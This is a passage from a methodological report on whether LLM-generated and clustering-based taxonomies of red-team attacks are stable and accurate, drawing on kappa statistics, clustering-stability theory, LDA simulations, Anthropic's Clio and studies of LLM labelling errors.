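None of these studies measured how much an unannounced update changes a taxonomy, but Tamme and colleagues tested a change in settings on 60 passages. Reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning budget raised the alpha between its runs from 0.76 to 0.82, while turning off Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning left its alpha at 0.84. Changing the settings also altered some assignments, so recording the model's name without its settings isn't enough.

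Updates to the labeller model make it especially hard to track harms over time. Suppose a team's January taxonomy has a privacy category and its June taxonomy does not. Attackers may have stopped seeking private information, or the provider may have updated the model. Running the January attacks through the June model helps to separate these explanations. If the privacy category is still missing, the new attacks can't be the reason, although ordinary variation between runs could be.

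### High kappa with missing themes

*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* compares variation within and between Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model ran six times, at a temperature of 0.7, on the same interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. The researchers grouped similar themes from different runs and kept those that appeared in at least three of a model's six runs.

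| Model | Average kappa | Themes kept | Runs in which each theme appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 6 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 5 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 4 | 6, 5, 4, 4 |

The researchers describe these kappas as almost perfect agreement, but half of Gemini's themes appeared in only three of its six runs, and only one theme from any model appeared in all six.

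In principle, kappa can be high even if several themes keep disappearing. For example, out of 100 possible harms, 40 might appear in all six runs, 50 in none, and ten in only three. Two runs would then agree on about 94 harms, including the 90 that appear in every run or in none. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 50.5, so kappa would be (0.94 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.88.

This can't explain the results in the table, because the models had almost no stable themes. According to the paper, kappa compares the presence or absence of themes across all 15 pairs of runs. A theme found in five of the six runs is present in both runs of 10 pairs and in only one run of the other 5, so the runs agree on it in 10 of 15 pairs. They agree in 7 pairs on a theme found in four runs, and in 6 pairs on a theme found in three. Gemini's six themes therefore give an average agreement of 50%, GPT-4o's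 52% and Claude's 65%.

Adding the themes the researchers discarded would not raise agreement much, since a theme found in one or two runs agrees in at most 10 of 15 pairs. Raw agreement can't exceed 67% for any model, and kappa can't exceed raw agreement. Adding possible themes that no run found would raise raw agreement, but Gemini's kappa, calculated over all pairs together, would stay below about 0.61.

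The reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 must therefore measure something else, or the counts must be wrong. The paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between kappa and cosine similarity, so the kappas may partly reflect similar wording. The similarity scores are also questionable, because Gemini's average is 95.3% although most of its individual scores are no higher than 0.91. I would rely on the run counts, which are easier to interpret, and ignore the kappas.

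A theme's apparent stability depended on the model. Claude found the combination of art and psychedelic therapy in all six runs, while GPT-4o found a similar theme in four and Gemini in three. But the test was very small, with only one interview, and the six runs didn't have identical prompts because the prompt template included the seed as text.

### Whether agreement between models is confirmation

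*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* treats a theme as more trustworthy when several models find it. This is appealing because models built by different companies might not make the same mistakes, and a theme that they find independently is probably in the data.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence for a category when their errors are independent. Suppose a model proposes a category 90% of the time when the attacks support it and 20% of the time when they don't, and that both cases are equally likely beforehand. If one model proposes the category, the probability that the attacks support it rises to 82%. If three models propose it and their errors are independent, the probability is 99%. If all three always make the same errors, it stays at 82%.

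Different models are only partly independent as labellers because their training data overlap, and the shared data probably include many published lists of AI harms. The topic tags for Anthropic's red-team attacks have been public since 2022, and Harandizadeh and colleagues' 38 topics since 2024. If several current models sorted those attacks into similar categories, they might partly be reproducing categories from their training data.

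*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* uses human taxonomies published in 2024 or later to reduce this risk. This helps, but the models it tests are also recent.

Models can also favour the same subjects before they read any corpus. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) analysed what models wrote when the prompt didn't specify a topic. The model families differed clearly, but mathematics and programming were among the top five subjects for every model. Free writing is a different task from labelling attacks, so this result only illustrates how models can agree without evidence from a corpus.

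Using models from different companies may not add much independence. When applying Opus's codebooks, the four Anthropic models had an average alpha of 0.71 with one another, compared with 0.68 among four models from four other companies. The Anthropic models agreed more on all six topics, but the difference is small and may exist partly because an Anthropic model wrote the codebooks.

Agreement between models is more convincing when the category is specific. All three models in the interview study identified the therapist's method as Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. They are unlikely to have produced this label without the interview text. In contrast, almost any model would suggest "misinformation" for almost any collection of attacks.

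A simple check would ask each model to list likely harms before showing it the attacks. Agreement on a category already on those lists would deserve less weight. A stricter test would remove every attack on private information from the corpus and see whether the models still proposed a privacy category.

Four models can also all miss a reasonable interpretation of a comment. Najera and colleagues had a person label 40 of the comments alongside the four models, then revise the labels after seeing the models' answers. In nine cases, the person's revised label expressed an idea that was missing from their first label and from all four models' labels. These labels came from one person, so they aren't a standard of truth.

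Comparing models is still useful because their disagreements are informative. Shared training pushes models towards the same answer, so if they still disagree, the text or the category definitions are probably ambiguous. The main exception is when a model fails at the task, as Mistral-7B did with TopicGPT. Najera and colleagues therefore propose using disagreement to decide which texts a person should read. If three models all put attacks 6 and 7 under privacy but each put attack 5 in a different category, attack 5 is the one to examine.

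The models need to answer separately so that a reviewer can see where they disagree. After seeing the other models' labels, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine of their 40 answers, always to an idea that another model had already proposed. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but they would have hidden the original disagreement.

Using model disagreement to choose comments for human review also requires fairly settled categories. With free labels, the models split three or four ways on 987 of the 1,260 comments, so reviewers would still have to read most of them. With the experts' 17 categories, the models split that much on only 156. But this method would never flag a harm that every model overlooks, because the models wouldn't disagree about it.

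## Why repeatable categories can still be wrong

Agreement between runs, prompts or models shows that a taxonomy is stable. It doesn't show recovery, which is how well the taxonomy matches the groups actually present in the attacks. A procedure that put every attack into one category called "harmful requests" would be perfectly stable, and so would one that sorted attacks by their first letter, but neither would help a safety team understand the attacks.

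### Three groups, two clusters

Suppose a corpus has 300 red-team attacks. A hundred are requests for somebody's home address, a hundred are requests for ways to read a partner's messages, and a hundred are requests for a false news story. The attacks within each group are almost identical. For simplicity, each attack's position is a single number, with the address requests at 0, the partner requests at 3 and the news requests at 10. The analyst doesn't know there are three groups and sets k to 2.

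K-means now has to merge two of the groups. If they are a distance d apart, their shared centre is halfway between them, so the sum of squared distances is 200 × (d/2)², or 50d². Merging the address and partner requests gives a sum of 450, while merging the partner and news requests gives 2,450.

In this corpus, k-means finds the lower sum wherever it starts. Even if the centres start at 0 and 3, the partner and news requests share a cluster only at first. The centre of that cluster moves to 6.5, which is 3.5 from the partner requests. They are only 3 from the centre at 0, so they switch clusters. Every run ends with the same two clusters, which a labeller model might name "privacy violations" and "false news". Spying on a partner never gets its own category, although it makes up a third of the corpus.

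If the partner requests are at 5 instead of 3, merging them with either of the other groups gives the same sum, 1,250. Starting centres at 0 and 5 put the partner requests with the news requests, and starting centres at 5 and 10 put them with the address requests. About half of the runs will end each way. An analyst who saw this disagreement might conclude that the attacks have no clear groups, even though they have three.

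| | Groups at 0, 3 and 10 | Groups at 0, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum if address and partner requests merge | 450 | 1,250 |
| Sum if partner and news requests merge | 2,450 | 1,250 |
| Average ARI between two runs | 1 | about 0.55 |
| ARI between any run and the three real groups | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The runs are equally accurate in both corpora. Their agreement with one another differs only because one corpus has a tie for the best solution.

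Disagreement between two runs still sets a minimum for their error, because if they disagree about whether a pair of attacks belongs together, one of them must be wrong about that pair. In the evenly spaced corpus, two runs that end differently disagree on 45% of all pairs, so at least one run must be wrong on 22% or more, and in fact both are wrong on 22%. But agreement doesn't set a maximum for the error, because two runs that agree about a pair may both be wrong. With the groups at 0, 3 and 10, the runs never disagree and are still wrong on 22% of pairs.

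This argument assumes there is one correct way to group the attacks. When two lists use different criteria, such as harm and technique, their disagreement is evidence only against the claim that either list is the single natural way to divide the attacks.

### What the theory of stability proves

Analysts have long used stability to choose the number of clusters. They reason that with the wrong number, the algorithm has to split or merge real groups arbitrarily, and will do so differently each time. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this reasoning often fails.

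Their definition of stability involves new data as well as new runs. Suppose we draw two independent samples of m texts from the same source, cluster each, and extend both clusterings to every text the source could produce. With k-means, we do this by assigning each text to the nearest centre. The two clusterings disagree on a pair of texts if one puts the pair together and the other separates it. The probability that they disagree on a random pair is 1 minus the Rand index. The algorithm is stable on this source if this probability, averaged over many pairs of samples, approaches 0 as m grows.

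Ben-David and colleagues proved that an algorithm is stable whenever one clustering of the source scores better than all others. As the sample grows, the algorithm's choice scores almost as well as the best possible clustering. If only one clustering scores that well, the results from two samples must both be close to it, and therefore close to each other. The proof does not require k to equal the number of real groups. The corpus with groups at 0, 3 and 10 meets the condition when k is 2, so even a much larger collection of similar attacks would produce the same wrong answer.

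They also proved that certain symmetries make an algorithm unstable. For example, a source with equally common groups at 0, 5 and 10 is symmetric, so a sample and its mirror image are equally likely. If one leads the algorithm to merge the groups at 0 and 5, the other leads it to merge those at 5 and 10, and collecting more data doesn't help. In the 2006 paper, they could only conjecture that having several best solutions always causes instability. Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007) settled the question for k-means in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, at least for sources with a finite number of possible texts, where stability depends only on how many best solutions exist.

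A corpus with no groups can also pass the stability test. If texts are spread evenly along a line, the single best k-means solution cuts the line into k equal pieces. If k-means always finds this solution, its results would be stable with 2, 7 or 40 clusters. The earlier example of twelve attacks evenly spaced around a circle also had no groups, but it had four tied solutions, so the test would reveal a problem with the circle but not with the line.

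Small changes in the data can create or remove a tie between equally good clusterings. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the data has two equally large groups but k-means is set to find three clusters, so it must split one of the groups. Neither split is better, so the result is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, splitting that group is always better, so the result is stable. In a red-team corpus, a slight rise in one kind of attack could make a wrong list of categories repeatable in the same way.

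Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006), in another paper called *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, studied how much of the data has to change before the clusters do. If there is one best solution, replacing the entire sample makes little difference, but if there are several, the clusters go from stable to unstable when roughly √n of the n texts are different. For a corpus the size of Anthropic's, √n is about 200 attacks, or 0.5%, although the result gives only the order of magnitude.

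Rerunning k-means on the same corpus can miss such a tie. Suppose the evenly spaced corpus contains 99 address requests, 100 partner requests and 101 news requests. Merging the address and partner requests now gives a sum of 1,244, while merging the partner and news requests gives 1,256. With enough restarts, k-means will produce the first merger for every seed. A new sample with 101 address requests and 99 news requests would produce the second, so varying the sample is a harder test than varying the seed.

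### Where stability does help

These proofs assume an algorithm that always finds the lowest possible sum, which real k-means doesn't. In *Clustering stability*, an overview of the theory, von Luxburg (2010) argues that this assumption makes almost every k look stable. She distinguishes "jitter", where a boundary shifts slightly between runs and a few texts near it switch clusters, from "jumps", where the algorithm reaches a quite different solution because it started elsewhere. She suspects that jumps matter more in practice. They would also do more damage to a list of harm categories, since jitter only moves borderline attacks.

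Jumps between different clusterings across runs can show that k is too large. If a corpus has two well-separated groups and k is 3, some runs start with two centres in one group and some start with two in the other. The centres tend to stay in the groups where they started, so different runs split different groups. If k is 2 and each group starts with one centre, every run finds both groups. The overview reports a proof for two bell-shaped groups on a line, and von Luxburg expects similar results for a larger number of well-separated groups, given a good method of choosing the starting centres.

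When k is smaller than the number of groups, repeated runs of k-means may or may not agree. Von Luxburg places three groups at the corners of a right-angled triangle with two sides 10 and 14 units long, and sets k to 2. When the groups are equally large, k-means almost always merges the pair that is 10 units apart. When the groups stay in place but one group in that pair contains 60% of the data and the other two contain 20% each, some runs merge the pair that is 14 units apart instead.

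So a stable result is some evidence against having too many clusters, but poor evidence against too few. This is a problem for red teaming because merging two harms can hide one of them, as happened to the requests about partners, whereas splitting one harm makes the list longer than necessary.

Von Luxburg also describes a way to check whether clusters could be stable without reflecting real groups. Analysts can scramble the data, for instance by shuffling each dimension separately, and measure how stable the resulting clusters are. If clusters from the real corpus are no more stable than these, their stability is little evidence of real groups. The check is useful for data such as the evenly filled line, but it wouldn't help with the groups at 0, 3 and 10, because perfect agreement between runs would compare well with any reference.

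### What the theory leaves open for real attacks

The theorems concern samples that grow without limit, but a team has only one finite corpus. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that, without strong assumptions about the source of the data, there is no guaranteed limit on how far the stability of a finite sample can be from the true stability. A team that measures high stability on 5,000 attacks therefore can't use the theory to tell whether 5,000 was enough.

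The theory also treats texts as independent draws from one source. Red-team attacks often aren't independent, since a few crowdworkers wrote most of Anthropic's collection. Random samples from that corpus would reflect the same people's habits, which makes clusters look more stable than they would be with new attackers.

Von Luxburg limits her conclusions to compact clusters around a centre, and to perhaps ten clusters rather than a hundred. Clio can have thousands of clusters. Results about cluster centres also don't apply to HDBSCAN, whose clusters can have irregular shapes. None of this work covers a labeller model that proposes or merges categories. We can't use this work to predict how stable a taxonomy of real attacks will be, but its counterexamples refute the general claim that stable categories must be real.

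### Simulated documents with ten known topics

Nobody knows the true groups in real texts, so recovery can't be measured directly. Magsarjav and colleagues therefore defined ten topics themselves, each with its own probabilities for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and used them to generate 50 corpora of 1,000 documents. They then fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times with different seeds. They did this for five designs, ranging from topics with completely separate vocabularies to topics that overlapped heavily.

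The simulation favored LDA because it generated documents the way LDA assumes, and because the researchers gave LDA the correct number of topics when comparing its results with the true topics.

Their Instability measure starts from a set of similarity scores between 0 and 1. For each corpus it takes their mean and variance and calculates

Instability = √((1 − mean)² + variance²)

The reported value is the average over the 50 corpora. It is 0 when every score is 1. Magsarjav and colleagues calculated it from the similarity between the first fit and each later one to measure repeatability, and from the similarity between every fit and the true topics to measure recovery.

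The name "Instability" can mislead when fits are compared with the true topics. If every fit had a similarity of 0.6 to the true topics, Instability would be 0.4, even though the scores did not vary. Variation in the scores also has little effect on Instability. If half the scores were 0.5 and half were 0.9, Instability would be 0.303, compared with 0.300 if every score were 0.7.

In most of the tests, fits of the same corpus resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics:

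| What the researchers compared | Designs where fits were closer to each other than to the truth | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all words | All five | None |
| Top ten words, ignoring order | Four | Separate vocabularies: both values near 0, with the truth slightly closer |
| Top ten words, in order | Three | Separate vocabularies: the truth was closer. Slightly overlapping topics: about equal |

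The pattern makes sense if the fits share some of their errors. Suppose every fit is off by the same amount b, and each also has a random error with variance v. The average squared distance from a fit to the truth is then b² + v, while the average squared distance between two fits is 2v. Fits are closer to each other than to the truth whenever b² is greater than v. Magsarjav and colleagues' similarity measures don't follow this formula exactly, but the principle is the same. All 50 fits use the same corpus and model, so chance features of the corpus and flaws in the model affect them all. Averaging over more seeds reduces the random error but leaves b unchanged.

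The exception for separate vocabularies fits this explanation, since cleanly separated topics leave little room for shared error. But the result is a bit puzzling, because each topic in that design had 100 equally probable words and so no natural top ten. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose one.

Stability still helped indicate the number of topics. In most designs, instability between fits dipped, levelled off or changed noticeably near the true number, ten. The researchers also tried 13 to 28 topics on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts from 20 discussion groups. The word lists were most stable near 20 topics, but the full word probabilities were most stable at 13, the smallest number tried, so an analyst could have cited stability to defend either choice.

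LDA works from word counts, so these gaps may differ in size for clusters of embeddings. But the experiment shows that repeatable errors can occur even when the model suits the data and is given the correct number of topics.

### Clio's test on synthetic conversations

Anthropic ran a recovery test on Clio, a system much closer to those that sort red-team attacks. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning and religious or philosophical questions. Claude then generated narrower subcategories and 19,476 conversations to fit them, in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. The researchers then gave Clio the 20 category names, and it assigned each cluster to the best-fitting one.

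This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. This is good evidence that the summaries preserve the main subject and that the clusters rarely mix subjects. If Clio had merged two categories into one cluster, as k-means did with the address and partner requests, it could have assigned that cluster to only one of them, and the score would have fallen.

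Clio's error rate rose from 6% to 16% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful or unethical subjects, including drug manufacturing and dangerous home medical procedures. Of the material tested, this set most resembles red-team attacks. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the increase partly to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations, which lowered their quality, and partly to overlap between categories such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Both explanations are plausible, but real attacks also fall into overlapping categories.

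Neither score measures whether Clio would have produced the right list of categories, because it was given the list. The test also doesn't penalise splitting a category into too many clusters. If every conversation had its own cluster, Clio would only have to sort conversations into 20 named categories. The researchers report no repeated runs, so the 94% doesn't show how stable the results are.

They also let Clio build its own top-level categories from the same conversations, but judged the results by inspection and gave no accuracy figure. Most of the results looked sensible; conversations about academic cheating, for example, went mainly to a category on cheating and avoiding detection. But a significant share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Someone reading that name would probably not expect the category to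 include questions about international conflict.

Reviewers also checked 5,904 of Clio's assignments of real conversations to 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations didn't clearly belong. The titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary conversations and 96% of clusters from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The inaccurate titles for flagged conversations were usually too general about the type of harm. This kind of review can identify a bad category, but it can't show that a category is missing. The invented "privacy violations" cluster would pass because its name is true of all 200 attacks in it.

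Finding unknown harms is harder than anything in these tests. Every synthetic conversation came from a category someone had already thought of, and the categories averaged more than 900 conversations each, whereas a new kind of attack might appear only five times. A model asked to write about a subject will probably make it obvious, while a real attacker may disguise it as fiction or spread it over several innocent-looking requests. Claude models also wrote the conversations, summarized them and named the clusters, so the conversations may have been easier for Clio to interpret than text from other sources. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

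In a more demanding test, people outside the analysis team could write 20 attacks of a kind that no published taxonomy covers and hide them among several thousand others in a real corpus. The team would then run its usual procedure with several seeds, and the outsiders would check how often any category described the hidden attacks. This would measure both stability and recovery, but only for harms that the outsiders could imagine.

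## What an unstable taxonomy can and cannot say about risks

A team that has a taxonomy usually uses it to make claims. These may be that an attack worked, that a set of attacks forms one kind of harm, that this kind is new or the most common, or that the list is complete. If a second run produced a different list, it would undermine some of these claims much more than others.

| Claim | If another run gives a different list | If every run gives the same list |
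|---|---|---|
| This attack worked | The claim stands | It gains no support |
| These attacks form one kind of harm | Doubtful for attacks that the runs separate | More plausible, though every run may share an error |
| This kind of harm is new | Doubtful until someone searches the older attacks | Still depends on what the older collection contained |
| It is the most common | May be false under the other list | True of this corpus at this level of detail |
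| The list is complete | Doubtful if the other list names a harm that this one lacks | Still unproven |

### Claims about the attacks themselves

Whether an attack worked depends on the attacker's request, the AI's reply and the definition of success. If an assistant explained how to read a partner's private messages (attack 5), the team has a fault to fix whether the list calls this "privacy" or "stalking". The label affects whether an attack counts as successful only if the team defines success differently for each category.

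People still disagree about whether an attack succeeded, for reasons unrelated to clustering. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 attacks on the same five-point scale the attackers used. Agreement among the four raters, including the attacker, was only 0.32 (kappa). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and reached 0.55 at best when they left out the attacker's rating.

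The claim that a set of attacks forms one kind of harm has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that some attackers ask for ways to spy on a partner. Anyone can confirm this by reading a few of the attacks, and it stays true even if a run puts them under a broader heading. The strong version is that reading a partner's messages (5), finding an address (6) and finding a phone number (7) belong together. Run A groups them together, but run B puts attack 5 with the hurtful message to an ex-partner.

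For many purposes, a red team only needs to know that a kind of attack occurs. The small cluster about animal abuse on Anthropic's map was informative because it showed that people were trying such attacks, and this would be true even if most runs produced no animal-abuse category.

### How one split changes the findings

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 attacks, and two runs sort them like this:

| Category | Attacks, first run | Attacks, second run |
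|---|---|---|
| Obtain private information | 120 | |
| Find someone's contact details | | 70 |
| Spy on a partner | | 50 |
| Spread false claims | 90 | 90 |
| Twelve other categories | 65 or 66 each | 65 or 66 each |

After the first run, the team reports that obtaining private information is the most common harm, at 12% of attacks. After the second, it reports that spreading false claims is, at 9%. Both runs sort the same attacks, and they differ only in that the second splits the private information category. The ARI between them is 0.95, which most people would consider excellent.

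Merging two categories can also change which harm ranks first. Any two of the twelve smaller categories have at least 130 attacks between them, so merging any of the 66 possible pairs would create a new "most common harm". Because so many categories are similar in size, the top rank depends heavily on how finely the labeller model happens to divide each subject.

The split could also be mistaken for progress. If the team ran the first analysis in January and the second in June, on a similar mix of attacks, it might match "Obtain private information" to the closest new category, "Find someone's contact details". The count would appear to have fallen by 42%, and the team might credit a new safeguard for the drop.

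Reported test coverage changes too. Suppose the team has safety tests for finding contact details and for the thirteen categories that didn't change, but none for spying on a partner. Under the first list, all 14 categories have a test, so the team can report 100% coverage. Under the second, only 14 of 15 do, so coverage falls to 93%. A team could therefore raise its reported coverage by merging an untested category into a tested one.

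Anyone comparing the two lists would think "Spy on a partner" was a new harm, even though the same 50 attacks were there the first time. A new harm can also be missed. If 20 attackers ask for help faking a relative's voice, which nobody in the corpus had tried before, the labeller model might file their requests under "Spread false claims", and no new category would appear. To show that a harm is new, the team has to search the older attacks for similar requests, not just compare category names.

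Splitting a category can also be useful. Suppose 30 of the 120 attacks on private information worked (25%), 27 of the 90 false claims worked (30%), and no other category had a higher rate. A team using the first list would focus on false claims. But if the 30 successes were 7 of the 70 requests for contact details (10%) and 23 of the 50 requests to spy on a partner (46%), a team using the second list would see a serious weakness that the 25% average had hidden.

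*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar change with real data. It sorts risks that developers had described in their AI models' documentation, using two published taxonomies, one from Google DeepMind and one from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of risks identified by researchers. Under both, the largest category was about discrimination and toxic content, but it held 44% of the risks under the MIT taxonomy and over 62% under DeepMind's. DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for technical failures, so some of those risks went into the discrimination and toxicity category.

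The choice of taxonomy also determined which trends were visible. Under the MIT taxonomy, technical failures were the largest category in 2022, but discrimination and toxicity had overtaken them by 2024. DeepMind's taxonomy alone couldn't have shown this change because it lacked one of the two categories.

Completeness is the hardest claim to support. A second run can cast doubt on it if it produces a harm that the first list lacks, but no number of matching runs can establish it, because the corpus itself may have gaps. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that nobody had asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. In informal testing, they also found role-play attacks, in which the model agrees to act as a malevolent character, that were missing from the data they released. Repeated clustering of that data could not have revealed the missing attacks.

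### Why a share of attacks is not a real-world rate

Even if every run gave the same categories with the same counts, "most common" would still be a claim about a corpus. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on comparing attack success rates, distinguishes descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. Suppose one attack method succeeded 65% of the time in a test and another 40%. Saying that the first succeeded more often is a descriptive claim. Saying that it would also do so beyond the test is an inferential claim, and saying that it is the better method is an evaluative one.

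The same distinction applies to frequencies. "12% of these attacks sought private information" is a descriptive claim. "12% of malicious requests seek private information" is an inferential claim, which requires the attacks to be representative of malicious requests in general. "Privacy is our biggest problem" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on how often the attacks work and how much damage they do.

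Red-team attacks rarely represent malicious requests in general. A category's share of a corpus is

Share of category c = Σ (attacks by person w / all attacks) × (share of w's attacks that are in c)

where the sum is over all the attackers. People who write more attacks therefore have more influence, which matters for a collection such as Anthropic's, where a small minority wrote most of them. In the invented corpus, suppose one prolific worker used a template to write 40 of the 120 attacks on private information. Without that person, the category would have 80 of 960 attacks (8.3%) and false claims would have 90 (9.4%). One worker's absence would change the most common harm just as the split did, without any change in the clustering.

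Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to avoid obvious profanity and encouraged them to choose subjects within their own tolerance for risk. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common tags, which may partly reflect what people were willing to write about for a few dollars. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, typically on different topics, which probably made each topic's share of the conversations more even, because someone with a favourite subject usually had to think of four others.

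Rao and colleagues' comparison of three sources shows how much the answer depends on whom one asks. Alongside the developers' descriptions and the MIT Risk Repository, they used the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. These are the shares of four categories under the MIT taxonomy:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
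| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The labelling can't explain most of these gaps. People had already labelled the researchers' risks, but GPT-4o sorted both the developers' risks and the incidents, and malicious use was still more than five times as common among the incidents as among the developers' risks. Rao and colleagues treat the incidents as the record of real-world harm, and the incidents are the closest of the three sources to such a record. But journalists choose what to report, and slow harms such as rising inequality seldom make the news, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

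Ordinary users rank the risks in yet another order. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, using seven risk categories from a US government framework. The most frequent complaint was that the chatbots were unreliable or gave wrong answers. Someone paid to make an assistant say something offensive would have little reason to report unreliability or wrong answers.

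A red-team corpus cannot be used to estimate how often harmful requests occur in the real world, because it does not sample all uses of the system. Samples of ordinary use, such as the conversations that Clio analyses, are better suited to this, although they represent only one company's users.

### Labelling choices that reverse a conclusion

A team may want to compare two groups of attacks, for instance to see whether a new version of an assistant attracts or resists different harms from the old one. The best evidence on how labelling affects such comparisons comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. The name alludes to p-hacking, where a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a publishable result.

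Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as classifying hate speech, misinformation and political stance. They had 18 models label the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced about 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

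For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test with human labels and with each set of model labels. They asked whether the test found a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The human result was the reference, so a model could find a false difference, miss a true one or reverse its direction:

| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall error |
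|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice of label | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false differences column is a percentage of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two columns are percentages of the hypotheses where the human labels showed one. The overall error weights the two groups equally, so it is half the sum of the three columns. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. Newer models may do better, but the improvement from 8 to 70 billion parameters was much smaller than from 1 to 8 billion.

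Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where they showed a difference, some combination missed it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures include very small models that did little better than random labels. With only the seven best models, false differences were still possible in 69.7% of cases and missed differences in 68.1%.

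Baumann and colleagues report that rewording a prompt could change a model's accuracy considerably, yet in their regression predicting which conclusions would be wrong, prompt features made up less than 1% of the explained variation. The regression considered only whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was. If a prompt affected accuracy, that effect was counted under accuracy rather than under the prompt. All the predictors together explained just 15% of the variation. The regression is therefore a reason to doubt that adding examples or detail will prevent wrong conclusions, but it doesn't show that wording is harmless.

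The type of task and how close the result was to the significance threshold were better predictors of error. Error rates ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as identifying political ideology. When the human result was close to that threshold, the risk of a false difference approached 70%. A ranking of harm categories has similarly close results whenever two categories are nearly the same size.

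High accuracy doesn't prevent distorted estimates if the errors fall mainly on one group. Yang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Benchmark Illusion* with a simulated drug trial in which the true effect on side effects was 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors estimated the effect at 0.62. Two others were each about 94% accurate but missed side effects mostly in one group of patients. One estimated the effect at 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was, and the other at 1.43, which made it look much more dangerous.

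They then reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme, replacing the human essay scores with those of eight models. Every model's scores showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 in the original. In a second reanalysis, about Russian state television, the choice of model affected the main finding. The original study found that news reports tended to credit officials with good economic news. Some models' labels supported this, while others suggested that reports tended to blame officials for bad news.

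In red teaming, the worry would be that a labeller model is more lenient towards one assistant's replies than another's. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a paper on bias in labeller models, warns that a lenient model can make an online community look safer than it is. Because models err in different directions, a researcher who switches models partway through a project may reverse its conclusion without noticing.

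All of these experiments used categories or scoring rules that people had written beforehand. They are relevant to a generated taxonomy once the list is finished and a model assigns attacks to its categories. Generating the list adds choices that could make wrong conclusions more frequent, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The error rates of 31% to 50% shouldn't be applied to the categories themselves.

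### Whether a taxonomy should be repeatable at all

This report has so far treated changes in the list as a problem. Some researchers would object because they have different ideas of what a taxonomy is.

Hoyle and colleagues argue that if texts contain a meaningful structure, people or models should find it consistently, so unstable results are a reason for distrust. They compare topic modelling to content analysis, in which several people read the same texts, propose categories separately and revise them until they can apply them consistently. In a random sample of recent studies from outside computer science, 94% of those that used topic models did so to find categories for people to read.

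Real structure in the data can also produce unstable results, as it did when k-means had to sort three evenly spaced groups into two clusters. The disagreement between runs still seems informative, since it showed that neither grouping fit the data better than the other. Instability is therefore evidence against presenting one list of harms as the natural one, but much weaker evidence that the harms on it aren't real.

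Other researchers treat taxonomies as tools, so more than one can be sound at once. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a concept such as safety has many meanings, some of them conflicting, and that researchers must choose and define one before they can measure it. Rao and colleagues describe a taxonomy designed for the general public because its creators thought existing ones mainly served researchers and policymakers. On this view, a charity that supports victims of domestic abuse could reasonably prefer run B, which has a category for manipulating or spying on a partner, while a privacy regulator could prefer run A.

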